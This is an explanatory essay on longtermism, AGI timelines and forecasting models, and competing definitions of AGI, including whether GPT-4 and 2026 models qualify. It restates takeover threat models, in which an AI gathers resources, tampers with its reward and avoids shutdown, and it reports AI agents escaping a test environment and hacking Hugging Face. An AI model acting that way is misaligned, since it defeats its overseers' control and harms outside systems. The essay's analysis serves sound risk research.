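# Has GPT-4 and the progress since made AGI a present concern, and what follows for longtermist priorities?

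## Longtermism, and how distant AGI looked before GPT-4

Longtermism is the view that people today should treat making the distant future go better as one of their main moral priorities. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the name in 2017 for ideas that already had a following among effective altruists, people who try to use evidence and argument to work out how to do the most good. Many longtermists put the danger from artificial general intelligence (AGI) at or near the top of their priorities. AGI means, roughly, an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work, though definitions differ widely on how capable the system must be.

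When longtermists began working on AI, most forecasters placed AGI decades away. OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, much stronger systems followed, and many people brought their forecasts forward, some of them to 2027. Whether this makes AGI a present concern and means longtermists should rearrange their priorities depends in part on what they expected before GPT-4, and on how much their case for working on AI ever relied on when AGI would arrive.

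### The premises of longtermism

The argument for longtermism has three premises: future people count morally, there may be very many of them, and people alive today can affect how future lives go.

MacAskill compares distance in time with distance in space to argue that future people count. A child's suffering matters no less because the child lives on another continent or, on this view, in another century. Economists often discount later welfare, by something like 1.5% a year. At that rate, one person today counts for as much as about 1,700 people living five centuries from now, and anything much further off counts for almost nothing. Longtermists reject this kind of discounting.

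Greaves and MacAskill (2021), in *The Case for Strong Longtermism*, estimate how many people will live in the future. If humanity lasts only as long as a typical mammal species, it has over 200,000 years left, and the Earth may stay habitable for a billion years. Ten billion lives a century for a million years would make 10¹⁴ (a hundred trillion) future people, which is their deliberately cautious figure. Their main estimate is 10²⁴, because they give some weight to futures in which people settle other planets or conscious digital minds exist. Even if these futures are unlikely, their populations are so large that they account for most of the average across possible futures.

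The premise that people today can affect the long-term future is the hardest to defend, since the effects of most actions fade or become impossible to trace. Greaves and MacAskill reply that the world can enter a persistent state, a condition that tends to last for an extremely long time once it begins. If two such states differ greatly in value and the world has not yet settled into either, the effect of an action today that shifts the odds between them would not fade. Extinction is the clearest example, because humanity would not evolve a second time.

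Strong longtermism goes further, holding that influencing the long-term future is the most important moral priority of our time. The precise version in the same paper applies to the most important decisions people now face, such as how a society spends its money or which career a person chooses. According to this version, every option in those decisions that is close to the best overall is also close to the best for the far future, and does much more good there than in the near term. The far future here begins about a hundred years from now. Philosophers have raised serious objections to both views, but a longtermist can care about AI without accepting the strong one.

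### Existential risk and the case for AI

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second part of the definition matters for AI because a permanent world dictatorship would qualify even if everybody survived.

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, made the best-known case for counting AI among these risks in *Superintelligence* (2014). He defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every domain that matters. In Greaves and MacAskill's restatement of the worry, a human-level AI system could design a better version of itself, which could design a better one still, until the result was far more capable than any person. Whatever its goal, such a system would have reason to gather resources, because they would help it reach that goal, and to remove threats, because people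 might interfere. It would probably succeed because it would be so much more capable than they are. The system would not need to be malicious. In Bostrom's toy example, its goal is to make as many paperclips as possible.

The argument concerns what would happen once somebody built such a system, and its soundness does not depend on whether that happens in 2030 or 2100.

MacAskill has stressed a different danger, in which AI does exactly what its owner wants. An authoritarian state that reached superintelligence first could use it to dominate the world, police dissent, and eventually hand power to an AI successor that shared the ruler's ideology. Software does not age and is easy to copy, so the regime might last as long as civilisation. This would be a case of lock-in, an event after which some feature of civilisation persists for an extremely long time. Lock-in is a central theme of MacAskill's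 book for general readers, *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which presents society as still open to change but able to settle into one of several lasting forms.

In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about 1 in 6. The largest single risk was AI that does not share human values, at about 1 in 10. These are Ord's considered judgements, since there are no past cases from which to calculate them. Because the estimates cover a whole century, a reader could accept them and still expect AGI in the 2070s.

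Much smaller probabilities would have been enough. Greaves and MacAskill supposed a 0.1% chance of an AI catastrophe within the century, and that a billion dollars of well-aimed spending would avert one in a hundred such catastrophes, lowering the risk by 0.001 percentage points. On the cautious estimate of 10¹⁴ future people, every $100 of that spending does as much good as saving 100 lives, whereas $100 of bednets against malaria saves about 0.025 of a life. They concede that they have no hard quantitative evidence for the AI figures, and a sceptic may well think the one in a hundred is a guess. But the estimated benefit is 4,000 times that of bednets, so the AI spending would still do more good even if the guess were much too high.

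### Why start so early

Few people were working on the risks from advanced AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California and Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, two of the handful of organisations in the field, each had a budget of about $1 million a year, according to GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015). In 2016 Open Philanthropy, a large foundation now called Coefficient Giving, made AI a major priority.

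In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Holden Karnofsky, then the foundation's head, judged the cause by the foundation's usual criteria: how much was at stake, how little others were doing, and how likely money was to help. His biggest reservation had long been whether money would help. He thought AI on the scale he had in mind was "quite plausibly more than 100 years away", and that work on such a remote technology could easily be futile. He also believed that the risks he described did not apply to the AI systems of 2016.

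He changed his mind for two reasons. First, research fields and institutions grow slowly, and philanthropy is good at supporting them steadily over decades. Second, researchers could already start on some of the technical problems. For example, a capable enough system that learns by maximising a numerical reward might learn that the surest way to a high score is to tamper with the reward signal and then avoid being shut down.

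Karnofsky wrote in 2016 that the foundation would still have worked on the problem if the chance of such AI within twenty years had been negligible, but would have ranked it lower among its causes. He counted twenty years as "urgent" for a philanthropist because grants of this kind often take a very long time to pay off.

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, recalls that in the wider debate, people who thought advanced AI might come within ten or twenty years wanted to start immediately on safety research, international agreement about which systems are too dangerous to build, and protecting AI companies from theft. All of this could take decades. Their opponents saw no evidence that AI would become very advanced within thirty years and wanted to focus on bias, surveillance and poor working conditions. Toner considers both positions sensible, and the dispute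 was largely about timing.

### Language models and timelines

GPT-4 is a large language model. Such a model starts as a neural network, a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers that start out random. During training, the network receives a stretch of text and predicts what comes next, and a program then adjusts the numbers to make the right answer slightly more likely. This happens an enormous number of times, over a large share of the text on the internet. Developers then train the network further to answer questions and carry out tasks.

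Nobody writes the rules that a trained model follows. Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, contrasts this with ordinary programming, in which people spell out every step. Training avoids this work, but it requires vast numbers of examples and therefore a great deal of computing power, which costs money. Because computing power can be measured and priced, forecasters could use it to help predict the future of AI.

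A timeline is a forecast of when a stated milestone will arrive. It is best given as a probability distribution, but people usually quote only the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone is as likely as not to have arrived. This makes it easy to misread a median of 2060 as "AGI in 2060". One group of forecasters in 2022 did give 2060 as their median for "advanced AI". *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (Hadshar, 2023) reports that they gave a 5% chance of arrival before 2035 and a 5% chance of arrival after 2120, so arrival in 2045 would have been consistent with their forecast. A forecaster may also think arrival in the median year itself is unlikely. Someone who gives the milestone a 35% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2040 has a median of 2040, but gives each of the four years in between an average chance of less than 4%.

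For someone deciding whether to prepare for AGI, the chance that it arrives early may matter more than the median forecast. Open Philanthropy, for example, acted on a one-in-ten chance of early arrival.

### What forecasters expected from 2016 to 2022

That one-in-ten chance comes from *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, where Karnofsky (2016) thought it at least 10% likely that transformative AI would arrive within twenty years. Open Philanthropy later restated this as by 2036. Transformative AI means AI that causes a change on the scale of the agricultural or industrial revolution. It does not have to be general, so a system that did only science could qualify if it did science well enough.

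Karnofsky was fairly confident in the 10% estimate, but highly confident only that a thorough investigation would yield an estimate of at least 1%. He gave little weight to surveys of AI researchers because the respondents seemed to be answering off the cuff. He relied more on long discussions with three young researchers, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and Jacob Steinhardt, the first two of whom later co-founded the AI company Anthropic. They and a few colleagues tried to list the core problems that still separated AI from human performance, and the list did not look especially long. Karnofsky thought there was a real possibility that one to three more breakthroughs as broad as deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks, would be enough to close the gap.

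He admitted that three friends are not a representative sample and that he could not expect to convince many readers. Toner points out that he spent 8,500 words defending a probability of just over 10%, which suggests how bold the claim sounded.

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the same foundation, tried a more quantitative approach in a long draft report. Her four-step method uses the computing power of brains as a benchmark.

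1. Estimate how much computation a human brain performs, and assume that a transformative model would have to be about ten times as large, in case artificial networks are less efficient.
2. Estimate how much computation it would take to train a model of that size. Much depends on how long each practice attempt lasts, since a million attempts at a one-second task are far cheaper than a million attempts at a task that takes weeks. Cotra made the estimate in several ways, the most extravagant of which counted all the computation in animal brains over the course of evolution. She then combined them, and, as Epoch AI's *Grokking bioanchors* explains, kept back 10% for the possibility that all of them were far too low.
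3. Project how fast better algorithms will reduce the requirement, how fast computation will get cheaper, and how much developers will be willing to spend.
4. Find the first year in which developers can afford the training.

If S is the largest budget in a given year, p the price of a unit of computation and C the number of units required, the milestone falls in the first year when S/p is at least C. Because C is so uncertain, the forecast gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. Karnofsky estimated that the most demanding kind of training would cost about a million trillion dollars at 2021 prices, far more than the wealth of the world. The forecast calculates how soon the trends would close that gap.

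Cotra (2022), in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, gave her original results as roughly a 15% chance by 2036 and a median of about 2050. Other summaries put the median at 2052 (Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*) or 2055 (Karnofsky). These differences are small compared with the spread within the model. *Red teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* gives a median of 2090 under Cotra's conservative assumptions and 2040 under her aggressive ones, with the chance by 2036 ranging from 2% to 45%. When she announced the report, in *Draft report on AI timelines*, Cotra called the particular estimates "very much in flux".

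Cotra's method has held up better than the date she forecast. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander finds that she came close on spending and the price of computation but badly underestimated algorithmic progress, which she put at about 30% a year when the true figure was nearer 200%. She had acknowledged spending the least time on this input, and she drew mainly on one study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made the simplest gains. Because of this and a smaller error about the length of training runs, she forecast that the effective computation behind the leading models would grow 3.6-fold each year, when it actually grew 10.7-fold. At the actual rate, a thousandfold increase takes less than three years instead of almost five and a half.

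The last large forecasting exercise before GPT-4 was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran over four months in 2022. It included 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, who are people with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. Participants worked in teams, explained their forecasts in writing and could win prizes for good explanations. Forecasts closed on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

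To avoid a quarrel over definitions, the organisers asked for the probability that Nick Bostrom would affirm by a given year that AGI existed. A separate question asked for the date of "advanced AI", a single system able to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, answer questions across many fields, solve programming problems of job-interview standard and learn the video game Montezuma's Revenge within 100 hours of play. Hadshar gives the median answers:

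| Group | AGI by 2030 | AGI by 2050 | AGI by 2100 | Advanced AI: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 1% | 20.5% | 74.8% | 2060 (2035–2120) |
| All experts | 3% | 45.5% | 85% | 2046 (2029–2097) |
| AI experts only | 9% | 46% | 87% | 2046 (2029–2100) |

The bottom row should be read with caution because only five AI experts answered the AGI question and nine answered the other. Despite discussion during the tournament, the spread of the AI experts' answers about AGI roughly tripled, while the spread of superforecasters' answers shrank by 42%.

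It is hard to know how much trust the superforecasters' numbers deserved even then. They had earned their reputation on political and economic questions with short horizons, and Hadshar notes that there is little evidence that the skill extends to technical subjects or to forecasts decades ahead. Their answers also changed with the wording. In a survey just after the tournament, they gave AGI only a 13% chance by 2070, well below the 20.5% chance they had given that Bostrom would judge AGI to exist by 2050. A stricter definition may explain part of this, since the survey asked about cheap AI that could fully replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. But it cannot explain why 26% of them gave AGI by 2070 at least a 50% chance while 38% agreed that it would arise by the end of 2072.

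Other forecasters already expected AGI much sooner. On the day the tournament closed, the median forecast on Metaculus, a website that pools its users' predictions, was 2028 for a weak form of AGI and 2040 for a strong one. In January 2023, the forecasting group Samotsvety gave AGI a 31% chance by 2030. Several teams in the tournament had noted that AI was advancing faster than people had predicted and that other forecasts had recently shifted to earlier dates.

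Cotra's was one of them. She had finished most of her report within weeks of when OpenAI released its language model GPT-3 in 2020. By August 2022, seven months before GPT-4, she put the chance of transformative AI at 15% by 2030 and 35% by 2036, and her median had moved from about 2050 to about 2040. She had come to think that less capable systems would be transformative and that training on short tasks might be enough to produce them. Progress since 2020 had also been faster than she expected.

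## Whether GPT-4 or its successors already count as AGI

Some prominent people in the AI industry think AGI already exists. On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun. Three days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived.

Neither of them offered a definition. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) compared Astra with the many tests that researchers have proposed since 1950 and found that none of the tests is generally accepted. When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, 2026, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term" but has also suggested that it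 is "sort of" here (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*).

Nvidia sells the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra, and OpenAI is preparing to sell shares to the public, so both companies gain if people believe the claim. Their interest is a reason for suspicion, but it does not make the claim false. Whether the claim is true depends on the definition of AGI, and some definitions in use are much more demanding than others.

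### Breadth of ability

The lowest bar for AGI is generality alone. In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig argued that an AI system is general if it can take on tasks its designers never planned for. Unlike a chess program, the chatbots of 2023 could discuss almost any topic, work in dozens of languages and pick up a new task from a description or a few examples. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig treated how well the chatbots did these things as a separate question.

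Researchers at Google DeepMind think performance has to be part of the definition. In *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) grade general systems by how they compare with people on most non-physical tasks, including the task of learning new skills:

- **Emerging:** equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better
- **Competent:** at least as good as the median skilled adult
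- **Expert:** at or above the 90th percentile of skilled adults
- **Exceptional:** at or above the 99th percentile
- **Superhuman:** better than everybody

Above the bottom level, the scheme compares a system only with people who have the skill, so its written English is compared with that of literate adults. The system does not have to think as people do, be conscious, control a robot or have a job. Morris and colleagues believe "Competent AGI" comes closest to what most people had meant by AGI. They rated the chatbots of September 2023 as "Emerging" because these were competent at short essays and simple programming but not at mathematics or at getting facts right. The scheme's weak point is that nobody has listed the tasks, so "most" has no exact meaning.

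In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) tried to supply such a list. They define AGI as AI at least as versatile and proficient in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Their account of human thinking comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a map of mental abilities that psychologists built over a century by looking at which test scores tend to rise and fall together.

The "AGI score" covers ten broad abilities, such as reasoning, mathematics, working memory and visual processing. Each is worth 10%, and a total of 100% means AGI. Each ability divides into narrower ones with their own points. Of the ten points for reasoning, for example, four are for induction, two for deduction, two for understanding what other people know or believe, one for planning and one for adapting to unstated rules. An examiner tries the system on tasks of each kind and judges whether it can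 do them. The test has no fixed set of questions, which makes it harder for a company to train its model on the answers.

GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, scored 57%. GPT-5 got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, and it scored seven out of ten on reasoning, where GPT-4 had scored zero. But both models scored zero for long-term memory storage, the ability to retain recently learned information, such as the name of someone you met yesterday. In August 2026 the website of Hendrycks and colleagues still showed scores for only these two models.

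In *From Checklists to Clusters*, Reynolds (2025) objects to weighting the ten scores equally, because points for speed can make up for having no memory at all. Hendrycks and colleagues concede that a system could reach 90% and still have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend reporting all ten scores. The objection is a good reason not to use the total to measure how close AGI is, but it does not change the verdict, because a system without memory can never reach 100%.

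If the 100% bar were meant as a test of danger, I would worry that it is too strict in odd places. Drawing circles quickly with a mouse is worth one point, the same as planning, and a system that failed only at drawing circles would still not count as AGI.

 Full marks describe somebody who has mastered everything on the list, so plenty of well-educated adults would presumably fall short too.

More fundamentally, *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that psychologists validated these tests on people, and that nobody has shown that the same items measure the same abilities in a machine. A person who passes a law exam can usually handle related problems that were not on it, whereas a model may have trained on questions very like those in the exam. The same doubt applies to a scheme of ten faculties, including attention and social cognition, that, according to Fortune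 (2026), Google DeepMind researchers proposed in March 2026.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims about AI, and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, instead picked ten demanding tasks and would treat success at eight as strong evidence of generality. The tasks include laughing at the right moments in a film, mastering a new video game within hours and writing an Oscar-quality screenplay. Very few well-educated adults could write that screenplay, and Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* fairly objects that several of the tasks describe superintelligence.

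### Work and power

Economic definitions judge a system by its performance at work instead of its mental abilities. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2026) defined AGI for its panel of experts and forecasters as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that occupation. Running the system must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour. This definition is very demanding because a system fails it by falling short in a single occupation. A footnote gives a different standard, top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, which would be much harder to meet in many jobs.

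OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. Morris and colleagues place this definition at their "Exceptional" level. They also warn against requiring that a system actually be employed to count as AGI, because law or custom can prevent a capable system from being used. Profit is an even worse measure. OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly once considered $100 billion in profit as the mark of AGI, but Hendrycks and colleagues object that the iPhone has earned billions without being intelligent.

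Other milestones concern what AI could do to the world. One is transformative AI, which Karnofsky and Cotra tried to forecast. Another is a superhuman AI researcher, reached when an AI company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Some people reserve "AGI" for AI that is better than top experts at virtually everything, which is close to Bostrom's definition of superintelligence.

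### GPT-4 and the models of December 2026

The leading public models of December 2026, such as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. The table compares these models and GPT-4 with the main definitions of AGI.

| Definition | GPT-4 as released | Leading public models, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Generality alone (Agüera y Arcas and Norvig) | Passes | Pass |
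| "Competent AGI" (Morris and colleagues) | Fails; "Emerging" | Probably pass, but there is no agreed list of tasks |
| Well-educated adult (Hendrycks and colleagues) | Fails; 27% | No published score; fail if they still lack long-term memory |
| Professional work (Forecasting Research Institute) | Fails | Almost certainly fail, because of "every occupation" |
| Transformative AI | Fails | Not so far, though effects may lag behind abilities |
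| Superhuman AI researcher | Fails | No public evidence of a pass |
| Better than top experts at virtually everything | Fails | Fail |

GPT-4 is easy to classify, since it counts as AGI only if generality is enough. The newer models are hard to classify because their abilities are so uneven. In September, Astra scored 97.6% on the top tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems. It scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, which tests whether a model can operate a computer, though an office worker would find those tasks far easier than the mathematics.

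Famous mathematical results need similar care. Within days of Astra's release, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. But the AGI Society notes that, by OpenAI's account, a stronger, unreleased model produced the proposed proof, and Astra formalised and verified it. Feats by several systems do not show that any one of them is general. Even a model that could do all of this alone would have shown extraordinary depth in one field, while most of the definitions concern breadth.

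Financial markets offer some evidence about one milestone, transformative AI. Basil Halperin, an economist at the University of Virginia, estimates that each extra percentage point of economic growth should add about a point to real (after-inflation) interest rates. If investors expected AI to raise growth to 10% a year, real rates would be near 10%. They have risen by three to four points since 2021, partly because of spending on data centres, but Astra's release added little, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*. This is evidence of what investors expect, and they may be wrong.

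### The argument that AGI already exists

Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compare the chatbots of 2023 with ENIAC, a computer from 1945. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people now recognise it as the first general-purpose electronic computer because it could run many kinds of program. Later machines improved on this generality but did not introduce it. They think a chatbot without any flaws, including those people share, would be a superintelligence. In spring 2023, Microsoft researchers had more cautiously described "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4.

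Agüera y Arcas still holds this position. He tells Musser in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, whereas the first large language models were barely articulate but general. He argues that predicting text is special because doing it well requires knowledge of the world as well as grammar.

Morris and colleagues accept that generality is crucial but reply that a model that writes code or does mathematics unreliably is not yet good enough. Marcus, whose own definition requires reliability comparable to a person's, rejected the essay within about a week in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated* (2023). The dispute over GPT-4 was mostly about what "AGI" means, because both sides agreed that the model could attempt almost anything and often got things wrong.

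A stronger version of the case appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, when the models were much better. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields include philosophy, linguistics and computer science, argue that we should judge machines by the standard we apply to each other. We judge whether other people understand by what they say and do, without looking inside their heads, and we grow more confident as evidence accumulates.

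Erika Johnson, writing for Chen and colleagues' university, describes three tiers of evidence for general intelligence. The lowest tier covers basic literacy and adequate conversation. The expert tier includes gold-medal performance in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the superhuman tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the expert tier, and that this is already more than we ask of most people. They do not think a general intelligence has to be perfect, know everything or work like a human brain.

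In a comment on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, the philosopher Tim Maudlin objects to inferring intelligence from behaviour. He imagines an enormous table that lists a suitable reply to every possible input. It would hold a perfect conversation without being intelligent. When another person answers well, we also know that a human brain produced the answer, and we lack that knowledge about a machine. This is a serious objection to calling the models intelligent. It matters much less to worries about what they might do, because a machine that could design weapons or better AI would be dangerous whether or not it counted as intelligent.

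The more practical replies concern what the models still cannot do.

**Memory and learning on the job.** Ordinary use does not change the parameters a model learned in training. The model can keep what it learns during a task only in its context, which is the text it can consult while working, or in notes that other software stores for it. Hendrycks and colleagues regard this as an expensive workaround that will fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. Chen and colleagues answer a related complaint, that models need far more examples than children do, by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year. That is a fair reply about slow learning, but it does not address the failure to retain new lessons, because the slower chess master does retain them.

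The workaround can still be very effective. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a system can explore unfamiliar game-like environments and work out the goal without instructions. Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup and 99.9% on one that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels. ARC Prize, which runs the test, still declined to call Astra AGI, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, says the test covers only one part of human intelligence.

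**Reliability.** Halperin asked GPT-5.6, an earlier OpenAI model, to move some old playlists from one music service to another. It succeeded, but Halperin told Roytburg that it needed three hours of "babysitting". Chen and colleagues reply that people also make mistakes and have false memories, which is true, but human errors are easier to plan around. Another commenter on Daily Nous observes that a human expert can usually say which answers are shaky. An employer who cannot tell which tenth of the work is wrong has to check all of it, so unreliability counts heavily against a model meeting economic definitions of AGI, even when the average quality of its work is high.

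Chen and colleagues argue that AGI need not be able to do physical work, since paralysis did not make Stephen Hawking less intelligent. Most definitions of AGI also leave out physical tasks. The exception is the definition of AGI as AI that could replace nearly all human labour, because such an AI would have to cook, build and repair things as well as a person does.

None of these replies refutes the claim that AGI exists in the sense its defenders intend. But together they are a good reason not to infer that a model could replace a workforce or run a research laboratory just because it counts as AGI in that sense.

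### The powers behind the risk

Before GPT-4, longtermists' argument for worrying about AI required a system that could improve AI, acquire resources and get past people who tried to stop it. Whether that system was called AGI did not matter to the argument either.

A system that is deaf, slow with a mouse and very bad at remembering films would fail the AGI test that Hendrycks and colleagues devised, even if it were better than any human at designing AI. It could still set off an intelligence explosion, the very rapid progress that results when AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise this and use a separate term, "recursive AI", for AI that can carry out all of AI research and development without human input. They say such a system might arrive before or after AGI.

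An AI could also meet their definition of AGI without being dangerous. One that exactly matched a well-educated adult would qualify, yet most well-educated adults cannot do AI research. It might become dangerous if its owner ran a million copies and had them study the subject, but meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that this would happen.

Automating AI research matters more than any other single capability because it could produce the rest. If a system is a good enough researcher, its lack of long-term memory is little reassurance, since it may find out how to build a successor that has one. A sceptic can reply that the same weaknesses would hold back the research, because projects last for months, experiments need scarce computing power, and a researcher who keeps forgetting last week's lessons will make little progress. Memory and reliability therefore matter to the risk argument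 as possible bottlenecks in research, and people can measure how much they limit research without settling what AGI is.

Some dangerous capabilities do not require automated research. Hendrycks and colleagues also list AI that can create a pandemic pathogen, conduct cyberattacks on power grids or banks, or keep itself running and defend its existence. Information Age reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents escaped a testing environment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face. This happened two months before Brockman and Huang made their announcements, and would have been just as worrying without them. The danger that a dictator uses AI to lock in a regime depends on whether AI can do the work of the officials, police and soldiers who might otherwise refuse to cooperate, and much of that work is physical.

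The answer also depends on whether unreleased systems count. The Forecasting Research Institute counts only commercially available systems as AGI, but a company that had built a superhuman AI researcher would probably use it on its own projects before selling access. An intelligence explosion could then begin inside the company before AGI existed by that definition.

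## How far GPT-4 should have moved expectations

GPT-4 could not carry out AI research on its own or stop people from switching it off. It mattered in 2023 as evidence about later systems. How much it should have changed a forecaster's expectations depends on what it could do that earlier models could not, and on how much of that the forecaster had already expected.

### What was new in March 2023

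OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, three and a half months after ChatGPT, which at first ran on an older model, GPT-3.5. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), GPT-4 scored 298 out of 400 on a simulated US bar exam, the licensing test for lawyers, and GPT-3.5 scored 213. OpenAI placed these scores at about the 90th and 10th percentiles of test-takers. In the semifinal of a biology olympiad, GPT-4 reached the 99th percentile and GPT-3.5 roughly the 32nd.

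Other results were poor. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 both got two out of five on a school exam in English literature, and both ranked in the bottom 5% in programming contests. OpenAI had not trained GPT-4 specially for the exams. A minority of the questions appeared in its training data, so OpenAI also marked each exam without those questions and reported the lower score.

The bar exam percentile was probably too high. Martínez points out in *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* that it compares GPT-4 with people who sat the exam in February, many of whom had failed the previous July. Martínez estimates that GPT-4 would be at the 62nd percentile among first-time candidates. Among people who passed, it would be at the 48th overall and only about the 15th on the essays. The researchers who ran the original test reject this conclusion, according to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*. The dispute matters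 much less for forecasting than for deciding whether to replace a lawyer with GPT-4, because the 85-point rise over GPT-3.5 is the same whichever comparison group is used.

Some people had expected part of that rise. In December 2022, Bommarito and Katz found in *GPT Takes the Bar Exam* that GPT-3.5 answered 50.3% of the multiple-choice questions correctly, when guessing would have given 25%, and they expected a language model to pass that part of the exam soon. The essays were more of a surprise. Katz recalls in Chicago-Kent College of Law's *Just the Beginning* that "lots of folks" said AI would never be able to do them, but GPT-4 passed every part of the exam in March 2023.

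The exams got the headlines, but OpenAI's forecast of GPT-4's loss tells a forecaster at least as much. Loss measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. OpenAI trained a series of small models, none of which used more than a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation, and fitted a curve to their losses:

L(C) = aCᵇ + c

Here C is the computation used in training, and c is a floor on the loss that no amount of training can remove, because text can't be predicted perfectly. The exponent b is negative, so every tenfold increase in computation removes the same fraction of the loss above the floor. If b were −0.05, that fraction would be about 11%. Shortly after GPT-4's training began, OpenAI extended the curve to predict the model's final loss, and the prediction was very close.

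By this measure GPT-4 was exactly on trend. That is some evidence that progress would continue, since the curve could have flattened and did not. But we can't tell from a model's loss which abilities it will have. OpenAI also predicted GPT-4's success on most of a set of short programming problems, yet acknowledged that other abilities were still hard to predict. For example, on one test models must judge whether a bet was wise given the odds, regardless of how it turned out. Larger models had been doing worse on this test than smaller ones, but GPT-4 did well.

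OpenAI kept GPT-4's size, data and computation secret. Outsiders could see the improvement, but without these details they couldn't judge how soon the next one would come.

The boldest interpretation came from Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI. Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues there had early access to GPT-4, and in *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* they described it as an early, incomplete version of AGI. They tried to invent tasks that could not have been in its training data. In one, they asked the model, which in this version had been trained only on text, to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a programming language for technical diagrams. The drawing was crude but recognisable. When they removed the horn from an altered copy of the code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, it put the horn on the head.

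Another task was to stack a book, nine eggs, a laptop, a bottle and a nail so that they would not fall. GPT-4 suggested laying the eggs on the book in three rows of three, with the laptop on top. ChatGPT had suggested balancing the eggs on the nail.

Bubeck and colleagues also found that GPT-4 was bad at planning ahead. When it had to answer sums like 7 × 4 + 8 × 8 immediately, it was right only 58% of the time, even though every number was a single digit. It did far better when they told it to write out the steps. They thought it planned badly because it produces text one piece at a time and cannot go back to revise it.

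"Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence" acknowledges that its method was subjective and informal. An impressive example proves that a model can do something once, but is little evidence of how often it can. Outsiders could not repeat the experiments because the public version of GPT-4 was different, and they could not check whether the tasks were new because OpenAI had not disclosed the training data. The paper is good evidence that GPT-4 could do more than recall exam answers, but poor evidence about how far it was from AGI.

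### Who changed their minds

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning, both publicly revised their expectations. Hinton had thought AI smarter than people was "30 to 50 years or even longer away", according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. The University of Toronto's *CBS News travels to Toronto to explore the future of AI* reports that he had estimated "general purpose AI" was 20 to 50 years away, then revised this to "20 years or less".

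Bengio moved further, from believing that human-level AI was decades to centuries away to estimating 5 to 20 years with 90% confidence, as he recalls in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*. He first reacted to ChatGPT by looking for its failures, but within a month or two its command of language impressed him more. GPT-4 then showed progress in deliberate reasoning, which he had argued would need new ingredients. As far as he could tell, OpenAI had added none, only more computation and longer training or better data. In July 2023, he told US senators in *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* that LeCun had revised his own estimate too.

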